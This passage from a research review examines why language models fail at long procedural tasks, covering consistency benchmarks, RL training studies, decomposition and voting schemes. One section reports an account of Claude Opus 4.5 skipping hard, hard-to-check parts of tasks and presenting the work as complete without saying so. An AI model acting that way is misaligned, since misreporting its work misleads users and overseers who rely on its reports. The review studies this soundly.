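*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured consistency directly, using short questions that most people can answer. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote 136 sets of four questions, each with an original and three variants that changed details such as names, order or layout but required the same skill. They had 18 models answer every question six times, and used the results to estimate how often a model would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each question in a set four times.

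The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. They got at least one answer right in every set of 16, but got all 16 right in only 86% of sets on average, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than random errors would have caused. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right for only 61% of sets. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and right four times out of four on 97.5% of questions, so it failed nearly all its problem questions on every try. Across all 18 models, questions that a model never got right accounted for roughly half of the shortfall.

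However, the models usually had the skill that a set required. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a set, it usually had trouble with only one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly all six times. Different models often failed on the same variant. In one set of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and rarely failed the others. These failures resemble the checkers moves that Pushkin and Abbé found models repeatedly getting wrong, except that here the models tended to have the same weaknesses as one another.

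The exam is less informative about following procedures, because 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. A model may make these errors and still follow the procedure correctly. The 40 sets on mathematical and rule-based tasks, such as sorting lists and following formatting rules, are more relevant. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right for 98.3% of those sets, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon for 97.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2 for 83.3%. So at least some of the best models make almost no errors on short written procedures. However, these models wrote reasoning before they answered, and Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the same sets fell to 55.1% when it wrote much less.

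Some wrong answers fit the explanations researchers have proposed for failures on procedures. An AI judge sorted the errors by cause and found 132 in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple written procedure, 111 of them by the smallest models. In 42 cases, the model worked out the right result and then gave a different final answer. About 8% of all wrong answers fit the shortcut view instead, because the model solved the familiar version of a riddle whose key detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. The judge was Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models in the test, but a second judge from Google assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

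Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the results exaggerate how often models fail on everyday questions. The human comparison is also incomplete, because nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

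Every question takes a single answer, so the exam can't show whether consistency falls during a long job. For evidence on agents, Kelly and colleagues cite *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which Rabanser and colleagues (2026) found that consistency between runs had improved more slowly than overall accuracy. An agent's average accuracy can therefore rise while it still succeeds on one attempt at a job and fails on the next.

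### Why long jobs fail

The tasks behind METR's time horizons are self-contained, clearly specified and graded by a program. METR found that agents performed worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Its November 2026 tests included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations the models designed useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

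Figures from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compared the task lengths at which models reach 80% success on real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates of the lengths METR's tests would give for the same models. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, they were converted from scores on a general capability index, not measured by running METR's tests on those models. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

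Even if the true gap is much smaller, weak rule-following alone is unlikely to explain it. METR's long tasks also require many correct steps, and the models often complete them. Real work also involves unstated goals, background knowledge that only colleagues have, and results that are hard to judge. A model can follow every written instruction and still fail because nobody wrote down an important requirement.

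Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes failures that are closer to abandoning a rule. Its author, who mainly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, found in April 2026 that they often stopped early on large, loosely specified tasks and presented the work as finished. For example, when told to reproduce a research paper, run some further tests and be thorough, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. It tended to skip the parts that were harder to do and harder to check.

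When the author then asked whether it had completed all the instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it hadn't. It evidently still had access to the instructions, so forgetting doesn't explain the omissions. Random slips don't explain them either, because the model tended to omit difficult parts. It could state the rule but didn't follow it, so it fell short of the standard of first-principles understanding. The author tentatively suggests that training had rewarded work that looked complete, because graders couldn't easily tell when a difficult part was missing.

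This is one experienced user's account, so it can't show how common the behaviour is or what causes it. The author ran agents unsupervised for long periods, often on very difficult tasks, and warns that this is not typical use. The author also says it was often unclear whether a model was unwilling or unable to do the work. Opus 4.6 stopped early less often than Opus 4.5, and the author gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year. Newer models have since replaced both, so the account is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

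An agent that has lost context can look like one that has abandoned a rule. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) list three typical failures: losing track of an earlier decision, drifting away from the goal, and declaring a half-finished job done. Agents often work from summaries of their earlier steps, because the full record may not fit in the model's context. If a summary omits the instruction to exclude papers below 70%, the agent will stop applying the cut-off, however well it understood it. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether the instruction was still in the model's context when it went wrong. Chen and colleagues also report that the same model can complete longer tasks with better surrounding software, which suggests that a poor grasp of the task was not always what limited it.

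Weak rule-following therefore seems to cause some failures on long jobs but probably not most of them, at least for the strongest models. Those models follow short written procedures almost perfectly, and they struggle most where goals are vague and results are hard to check. The evidence for other causes is mostly indirect, because few of these studies trace a failed job back to its first mistake. The evidence is weakest for long, repetitive work under a single explicit rule. METR's definition of a long task excludes such work, *Humanity's First Exam* contains only short questions, and a freelance project can succeed without any work of this kind.

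## How far training closes the gap

What training rewards partly determines whether a model learns a procedure or only a way to score well. Some training methods evaluate every step, others evaluate only the final answer, and some also factor in the model's confidence. Most of these methods improve performance on tasks like those used in training, but it is harder to show that the improvement carries over to longer chains of steps or changed rules.

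### Feedback on steps and on answers

Suppose a trial splits 48 people equally between melatonin and a placebo. In each group, 12 people fly east and the rest fly west. To find how many fly west, a model should add 12 and 12, then subtract the result from 48 to get 24. A model that halves 48 also gets 24. If only 10 people in each group flew east, the right answer would be 28, but halving would still give 24. Outcome-based feedback, which checks only the final answer, rewards both methods equally on the original problem. Process-based feedback, which judges each step, would reject the halving.

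Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared these two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One version of their model was trained on worked solutions written by people. Another was given only five worked examples, then trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right final answer. Their error rates on final answers were similar, at 22.3% and 23.5%. But among solutions that reached a correct answer, human raters found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the first version's and 19.8% of the second's. The raters often disagreed, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

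However, judging only answers did not always lead to bad steps. Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score solutions, and used them to guide training and to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. When a model had first learned from worked solutions, the share of correct answers that contained wrong steps fell to 3.4% with a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right, and to 3.8% with one trained on human judgements of each step. The answer-trained reward model had evidently learned to recognise good steps, though Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be peculiar to their dataset. Lightman and colleagues returned to step-level feedback in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), and later researchers cite both papers as evidence that rewards for final answers can hide invalid reasoning.

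Developers now train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning on final answers that a program can check, so people don't have to judge the steps. But with only a single score at the end of a long task, it is hard to tell what went wrong. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that researchers who train agents for long tasks are therefore returning to feedback on individual steps, including reward models that score each step and methods for working out which steps contributed to a success.

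### What a checked answer can teach

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program gives each attempt 1 or 0. A common method then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, without identifying which step made the difference.

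If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is a serious obstacle for chained tasks, because a model that completes a chain 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts on 92% of problems.

Since this method can reinforce only what the model already produces, it may not teach anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it mostly makes existing solutions more likely. Their test, called pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

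1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt at each problem, its average score rises from 3% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, where one success is enough, the average falls from about 96% to 50%, because the untrained model would almost certainly solve the first problem and would have a 92% chance of solving the second.

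Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, widened the range of problems the model could solve.

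Even if reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more likely, it could help greatly with long tasks. A model that gets 90% of steps right completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its step accuracy to 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time. The original model would have only a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, so the trained model would still be far ahead on pass@k at k = 1,024. On long tasks, a lead at large k can therefore come from making familiar steps more reliable as well as from creating a new ability.

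### Learning to combine skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that reinforcement learning had seemed to add little because the original models could already solve most of the test problems. They invented a task with 25 functions that alter text. If one function removes vowels and another reverses the text, applying them in that order to "tiger" gives "tgr" and then "rgt". The functions have meaningless names such as func_16, so a model can't guess from their names what they do.

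Llama-3.1-8B first learned each function separately. The researchers then trained it further on single functions, on pairs, or on a mixture, without showing it the definitions again. They tested it on combinations of functions that they had left out of this second stage.

Training on single functions hardly improved the model's accuracy on combinations. It reached about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on larger combinations. Training on pairs raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on combinations of three functions, and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four.

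Yuan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a form of supervised fine-tuning in which the model attempted the same pairs and learned to imitate its correct solutions. After several rounds it solved only 15% of new pairs and never more than 2.6% of triples, whereas the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 64% and 27%. A likely reason is that imitation discards failed attempts, while reinforcement learning also makes them less likely. But the model imitated only its own solutions, so good worked examples from elsewhere might still have taught it to combine functions.

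Accuracy fell as more functions were combined. If each function had the same independent chance of success, 64% accuracy on pairs would imply 51% on triples and 41% on combinations of four, but the observed figures were well below these. This may be partly because some functions lengthen the text, which makes later steps harder.

The errors also changed. Before training on pairs, most failures on triples came from ignoring the combination or misunderstanding how the functions fitted together. Afterwards, the model never ignored the combination, and its most common failure was getting a single function wrong. Another AI model classified these errors, so the exact shares are uncertain. But we would expect this change if training had taught the model a procedure it previously lacked, and it still sometimes made mistakes in carrying it out.

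Some of the skill carried over to Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Practice on text functions raised accuracy with three numbers from about 17% to 35%, provided the model had already learned the two-number version. Accuracy with four numbers reached only about 6%.

Other studies suggest that training has to include combinations of skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem required two of them together. In programming, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports 60–70% success on some unseen combinations of skills, up from almost zero. Combining skills may be easier in programming than in mathematical reasoning because it can often be done by joining pieces of code. In both studies, success stayed near zero on problems that required a qualitatively new method.

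### Tests of the disagreement

Two studies from 2026 examined the dispute in more controlled experiments and reached different conclusions. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic problems that used arbitrary symbols instead of numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result from a starting value, and in others it had to find the starting value from the result. The model first learned from solutions that worked forwards, backwards, or in a mixture of both.

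After reinforcement learning on longer problems, models that knew only one direction levelled off at about 50–60%. Models that knew both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which direction suited which problem, and no new method appeared. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also joined problems into chains of three to five parts. Reinforcement learning improved performance on these only if the earlier examples had included two-part chains, even though the model had already learned the separate skills.

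They describe this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. This may be because Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model sometimes solved, whereas this experiment started with longer chains. A model that never succeeds gets no useful training signal. Results in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fit this explanation. On chains of four text functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised warm-up training on combinations raised accuracy to 40–48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50–61%.

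Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, reached a more favourable conclusion about what reinforcement learning adds. They trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters, so they knew all of its training data and could check every step it wrote. If the rules let it replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", for example, it could reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a".

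The network had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens. The original network solved no problems in the two hardest groups within 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16. It had learned to merge several steps into one, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". These merged steps follow from the rules and are always valid, unlike heuristics that work only on familiar inputs.

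Imitating correct solutions worked less well in this experiment too. A solution can reach the right answer despite an invalid step, and imitation copies that step. Reinforcement learning discourages steps that are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. As long as bad steps usually lead to wrong answers, it is therefore better at removing them than the melatonin trial example might suggest.

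Abdulsalam and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty where the step-by-step solution was too long, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. It applied its merged steps correctly to new variable names, so it had not just memorised strings. In seven of nine circuits, it also replaced "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" with X, which is valid because the part in brackets is always false. Training had never required this step, but the model had practised related steps in which the part in brackets is also always false.

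This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build steps that the original model almost never produces. But the ordinary solution was longer for the hard problems than for the easy ones, so the original model might have solved more of the hard ones with a higher output limit. The network also needed to have seen rules applied in long sequences during pre-training. Reinforcement learning seems able to assemble new procedures from parts a model already has. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning often added little on standard tests.

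### Training on longer chains

A direct way to improve performance on long tasks is to train on them. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) did this by joining GSM8K problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem. In one example, the first answer is the $10 a babysitter earns. The second problem prices a wallet at ten times that amount and asks how much more a girl needs to buy it. The answer, 5, becomes the number of pages in each letter a man sends to two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. A mistake about the babysitter's pay would change both later answers.

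The model, Qwen-2.5-3B, trained first on single problems, then on chains of two, three, four and finally five. A program checked only the last answer in each chain. The table compares the results with those from reinforcement learning on single problems alone, using the same amount of compute.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
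| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

Gradually increasing the length was essential. Training only on chains of five left accuracy on them at 1.5%, and training on a random mixture of lengths reduced it to zero. Motwani and colleagues show why this can happen using a simplified mathematical model, in which the number of attempts needed for a useful training signal grows exponentially with length if training starts on full-length chains, but much more slowly if the language model masters each length before moving to the next.

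Most of the improvement did not come from solving single problems better. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 82.8% on single problems would imply 69% on pairs, but the model initially got 35%. Motwani and colleagues account for the difference with a second factor:

sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

Here sⱼ is the probability that every answer up to problem j is correct, p is the accuracy on single problems, and σⱼ stands for the extra skills needed at that length, such as keeping track of earlier results. For pairs, the published figures imply that σ rose from 0.51 to 0.79. The improvement in p alone would have raised accuracy on pairs to only about 38%, rather than the actual 58.5%.

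These figures qualify the lesson that small gains in step accuracy multiply the length of task a model can complete, because that holds only if accuracy on separate steps carries over to the chain. However, σ includes the effect of anything that makes later problems harder. Joining the problems changes their numbers, for example, so the model may have struggled with harder arithmetic as well as with carrying results forward.

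Motwani and colleagues also found that the trained model kept its lead on chains of six to eight problems when allowed 128 attempts. They concluded that it had learned new capabilities. Better tracking of earlier results may count as a new capability, but making an existing skill more reliable could produce the same lead.

The training also improved accuracy on some tasks that were not built as chains. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after reinforcement learning on single problems. Accuracy more than doubled, to 47.1%, on a set of logic problems, but fell slightly in geometry.

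*Composition-RL* (2026) describes a similar method with larger models. Training on pairs of problems instead of single ones raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. These scores are much higher than those Motwani and colleagues obtained, but the chains were only one problem longer than those used in training.

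He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested a wider range. Their model had to apply a series of operations to structures such as lists. For instance, counting positions from 0, inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. Deleting the item at position 0 then gives [2, 4, 3], and inserting 5 at position 1 gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

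The models were trained on sequences of length 5 to 10 and tested on lengths up to 30. Reinforcement learning on whole sequences improved performance at the longer lengths, though accuracy still fell as the sequences grew. Training on single operations helped little once insertions and deletions alternated. Models fine-tuned on worked solutions did well at the training lengths, but their accuracy dropped sharply beyond them, as it had when Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 to multiply.

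Branching, like length, made tasks harder. Even the model trained on whole tasks deteriorated quickly when a task split into branches whose results had to be combined later. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found a related weakness in Countdown. What the model learned through reinforcement learning carried over to problems with more numbers than it had practised with, but it remained poor at expressions with most of the operations on the right-hand side, such as a − (b × (c + d)). Success on one long task may therefore be a poor predictor of success on another that combines its steps differently.

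He and colleagues also varied the threshold that determines whether two points in a graph are connected. The model trained on whole tasks still did better than the original, by an amount that depended on the graph's difficulty. Of these training experiments, this one comes closest to testing a changed rule. But the researchers were testing whether the model could handle graphs with a different structure, so the result doesn't show that it would obey a new cut-off for including papers.

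The fairly small open models in these studies extrapolate only modestly, to at most three times the longest training length, and their accuracy declines as length increases. Leading developers train much larger models on far more tasks, and the best of those models can apply invented rules and follow short written procedures almost perfectly. Training has evidently closed much of the gap for short tasks, but outsiders can't tell how far beyond their training lengths the strongest models are working.

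### Rewards for accurate confidence

Rewarding only right answers encourages guessing in training, as it does in tests. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes training in which the model also states its confidence, q, and loses reward if q is far from the result. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

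The exact formula matters because a logarithmic penalty, although it also favours accurate confidence, can reward an answer that is certain to be wrong more than the best available one. Suppose the best available answer has a 34% chance of being right. Giving it with 34% confidence would score an average of 0.34 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.64, for a total of −0.30. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores 0. In a simple prediction task, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give wrong answers with zero confidence, so its confidence was perfectly accurate but none of its answers were right. The model trained with the Brier penalty was right 34.4% of the time, and its confidence was off by about 2 percentage points on average.

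A model can apply a threshold properly only if its confidence is accurate, because the threshold refers to a real probability. A model that overrates papers will include too many, however carefully it compares its ratings with the cut-off.

Accurate confidence is not sufficient, partly because it need not distinguish one paper from another. If 60 of 200 papers are relevant, a model that rates every paper at 30% is right on average, but a 70% cut-off would exclude all 60 relevant papers. The model also has to compare its confidence with the cut-off and act on the result. The reward above contains no threshold, so a model could earn the maximum without learning to include a paper at 72% and leave out one at 68%. Moon's small models often failed at this even when the prompt supplied the probability. Fine-tuning on stated thresholds provides the missing training signal, but in Moon's experiments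 the resulting behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

### What a convincing success would show

None of these training studies tests unseen lengths, unseen rule values and new wordings together, and a model that handles each change alone may still fail when they are combined.

For the screening task, researchers could train a model on batches of up to 50 papers, with cut-offs of 60% and 80% given as direct instructions. They could then test it on 500 papers with a cut-off of 70% or 90%, expressed as how bad it is to include an irrelevant paper compared with missing a relevant one. They would need to record the model's estimate for each paper to tell a poor estimate from a failure to apply the rule.

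A model that had learned the procedure would drop only the papers between the two cut-offs and would be as accurate at the end of the batch as at the start. It would make the same decisions despite irrelevant changes to the prompt, such as a request for short answers. Its estimates would also have to match how often people who checked the papers independently found them relevant. Chen and colleagues warn that if the signals used to train and to evaluate an agent rely on the same assumptions about progress, they can have the same errors.

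The test would also have to be large. If errors are independent, researchers would need about 9,000 steps without a mistake to be 95% confident that a model makes fewer than one error in 3,000 steps. That is about 28 perfect runs of the original 200-paper task.

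## What decomposition and outside code can add

A system can be reliable even if the model inside it is not, as long as something other than the model controls the procedure. In the melatonin task, an ordinary program could send the 200 papers to the model one at a time and ask how likely each is to be relevant. The program would compare each answer with the 0.7 cut-off itself, so the model would not need to see the cut-off or keep track of it. The program could then ask for the number of participants in each included paper and add them up.

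This is an example of decomposition, splitting a task into small subtasks and giving each one to a separate model call or to ordinary code. Moving the exact steps into code removes only a small part of the risk. Of the 320 steps, the program takes over the 60 additions and the comparison in each of the 200 decisions. The model still has to make 200 estimates and extract 60 numbers. If it gets 99.9% of its steps right, the chance of a correct total rises only from 73% to 77%. Larger gains require making each call more accurate or catching its errors.

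### Ought's placebo questions

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how the research organisation Ought used decomposition to improve Elicit, its AI research assistant. In one task, the system had to read a report of a randomised trial, determine whether the trial used a placebo and, if so, describe the placebo. Elicit's existing method ranked the report's paragraphs by relevance and gave only the top one to the model, text-davinci-002. This method classified 71% of 48 trials correctly and described the placebo correctly for 25% of 20 trials.

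The researchers traced each failure to the step that caused it. All 14 misclassified trials had used a placebo, and the ranking step had missed the passage that stated this most clearly. In the new version, the model answered the question separately for every paragraph, and a fixed rule combined the answers. The rule returned "no" if any paragraph indicated no placebo, and otherwise "yes" if any paragraph indicated one. For the descriptions, the model used several relevant paragraphs instead of one. Accuracy rose to 98% on classification and 65% on description. Checking single steps resembles step-level feedback in training, except that the researchers changed the workflow instead of the model's weights.

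People designed the split, and nearly all the improvement in classification came from the questions about single paragraphs. The designers also had the model list the groups in each trial and judge whether one of them received a placebo, which is how they read papers themselves, but this contributed almost nothing. Whenever the model found a likely placebo this way, it also found that participants might be able to tell which group they were in, so it answered "unclear".

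Reppert and colleagues then tested a rule that used no model. It returns "no placebo" if a paper contains words such as "open-label". Otherwise, it returns "placebo" if the paper contains words such as "placebo", and gives the first matching sentence as the description. The rule classified 94% of the trials correctly, two trials fewer than the elaborate method, but only 10% of its descriptions were right.

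The keyword rule works for classification because authors nearly always use standard words to say whether there was a placebo. It works less well for describing the placebo, because the first sentence that mentions one often doesn't say what the placebo contained. Even for classification, the rule is a heuristic and can give the wrong answer even if a program applies it perfectly. One paper in the dataset lists the absence of an "attention-placebo control condition" as a limitation, and a program that looked only for "placebo" would misclassify it. Keywords also help less with questions such as how well participants kept to a treatment, which authors describe in many ways. An explicit rule is enough when a few predictable words reveal the answer, but someone has to read a sample of papers to find out whether they do.

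The gains from splitting the task would probably be smaller today, because current models can process a whole paper at once. The model in the study could handle only about 4,000 tokens, less than most papers contain. When the researchers put as much of each paper as they could into a single prompt, the model scored 69% on classification and 30% on description.

### A cut-off that developers set once

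For some questions, Ought's developers also kept a relevance cut-off outside the model. Their program gave the model a question and a paragraph, then measured how probable the model found the reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If that reply has t tokens and the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, the score is

exp((ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₜ) / t)

The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A high score means the paragraph is probably irrelevant, so the program kept only paragraphs that scored below a fixed cut-off.

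The developers chose the cut-off by testing, preferring to let in some irrelevant paragraphs rather than lose relevant ones, and then used it for every task. When the question was how well participants kept to their treatment, the share of relevant paragraphs that reached the model rose from 9% to 76%, partly because the old method had let through only one paragraph. However, when the question was which experiments a paper reported, only 14% of the paragraphs that passed were relevant, and the model had to disregard the rest when it wrote the answer.

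The comparison itself cannot go wrong, as with the program that applied Moon's abstention thresholds. But the score is not the probability that a paragraph is relevant, so a researcher would have to recalibrate the score before using a 70% cut-off.

### Voting on each step

A program can also put the same question to a model several times and take the majority answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, each attempt is right with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The majority of three attempts is then right with probability

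p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If p is 90%, this gives 0.729 + 0.243, or 97.2%. If p is 40%, it gives 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2%, so voting makes the result worse.

In the screening task, taking three votes on every step would raise step accuracy from 99% to 99.97% and the chance of a correct total from 4% to 91%.

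With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer. Voting helps less when correct answers differ in form. *DIANOIA* (2026) gives the example of programming, where two correct programs may share hardly any text and so don't count as votes for the same answer. On one set of programming problems, voting over five attempts raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

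The assumption that errors are independent matters most. Suppose a model has 90% step accuracy because it always fails on 5% of steps and gets 94.7% of attempts right on the others. Three votes then raise its accuracy to 94.2%, not the 97.2% expected if errors were independent, and more votes can't raise it above 95%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a similar limit for agents whose errors have a shared cause.

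### A million moves without an error

The reasoning models in the Apple study failed at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight or more disks; eight disks take 255 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small, non-reasoning model.

Each move took at least three separate model calls. Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, and a program copied both into the next prompt. Because no prompt contained the earlier history, old mistakes and irrelevant text could not build up in the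 context.

For each move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, requiring a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model makes one error in 1,000 moves. Without voting, it has practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. If the winning answer for each move must lead by two votes, the chance rises to about 35%, and with a lead of three it is about 99.9%. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need few additional votes per move.

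The program also discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with around one in 1,000 shorter ones. Discarding suspect answers also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, the kind of repeated error that voting fails to correct. One move still took 18 votes. Meyerson and colleagues print two wrong answers for that move, and in both the model took disk 14 to be on top of a peg when the top disk was disk 2.

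People supplied nearly all of the procedure. They put the strategy in the prompt, made each move a separate step, and wrote the programs that read the answers. They also chose the model and the voting lead after measuring error rates on moves whose correct answers they knew. The researchers acknowledge that a short program could have solved the whole puzzle, but they wanted to test execution alone. Their result is strong evidence that an error-prone model can carry out a very long procedure when other software tracks its progress and filters out its mistakes, but it does not show that the model could have organised the work itself.

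### When the same step keeps failing

Pushkin and Abbé tested how far this approach extends, using the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle. They compared making one call per move with letting the model make as many moves as it could before restarting from the position it had reached. Both methods limit how much text builds up, but one call per move generally worked better. Isolating each step therefore seems to help in ways other than keeping the context short, probably because there are no earlier errors to cause self-conditioning. GPT-5.2, however, did better with restarts on some larger puzzles.

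Isolation also lets an error carry into every later step, because a model that receives only the current position has no earlier moves to check it against. In the checkers puzzle, o4-mini usually chose the right move but made mistakes writing out the new board. On its hardest moves, it tended to leave one red checker out of a long row, so the next call started from a board one cell too short.

Voting can't repair a mistake that most of the answers share. If each answer has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of selecting the right answer to 23%, and a lead of five reduces it to 12%. A single move that the model consistently gets wrong is therefore enough to make every attempt at a puzzle fail. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers on each side, none with 15 and 96% with 16. If length had been the main obstacle, the model would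 have done worst on the longest puzzles, those with 16.

Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, first has the model give several single-move answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, once from the current position and once from the previous one. The program discards any prediction that conflicts with the move already made. It counts each remaining prediction as one vote for the current move it gives, and repeats the process until one move leads by three votes.

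Looking ahead helps because a move that is hard at the start of an answer can be easy in the middle. With 15 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when its answer started at that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. With ordinary voting, o4-mini solved 16% of puzzles with 12 checkers on each side and none with 13. With LEAD, it solved 56% and 76%, but used nearly five times as many tokens as with voting on the larger puzzle.

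LEAD only looks ahead when the first answers disagree. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, 17 answers will all be that wrong answer about 17% of the time, and the program will accept the mistake. To avoid false agreement on the puzzle with 17 checkers, Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of GPT-5.2's first answers to 70. They could anticipate the problem because they knew the solution and had measured the error rate on every move. Someone using the method on a new task would not have that information.

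### Running code instead of imitating it

A few lines of code could update a checkers board without error, but Pushkin and Abbé did not allow outside tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the program-aided approach, in which the model writes its reasoning as a program and a computer runs it. The model then only has to turn the problem into code.

Using outside code could help because code expresses a procedure more clearly, or because a computer is better at carrying it out. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by testing six models on problems from 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting and geometry. The models first reasoned in words. They then wrote a program and worked out its result themselves, and finally a computer ran the same program.

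| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model reasons in words | 17.2% |
| Model writes a program and works out its result | 17.4% |
| Computer runs the same program | 48.8% |

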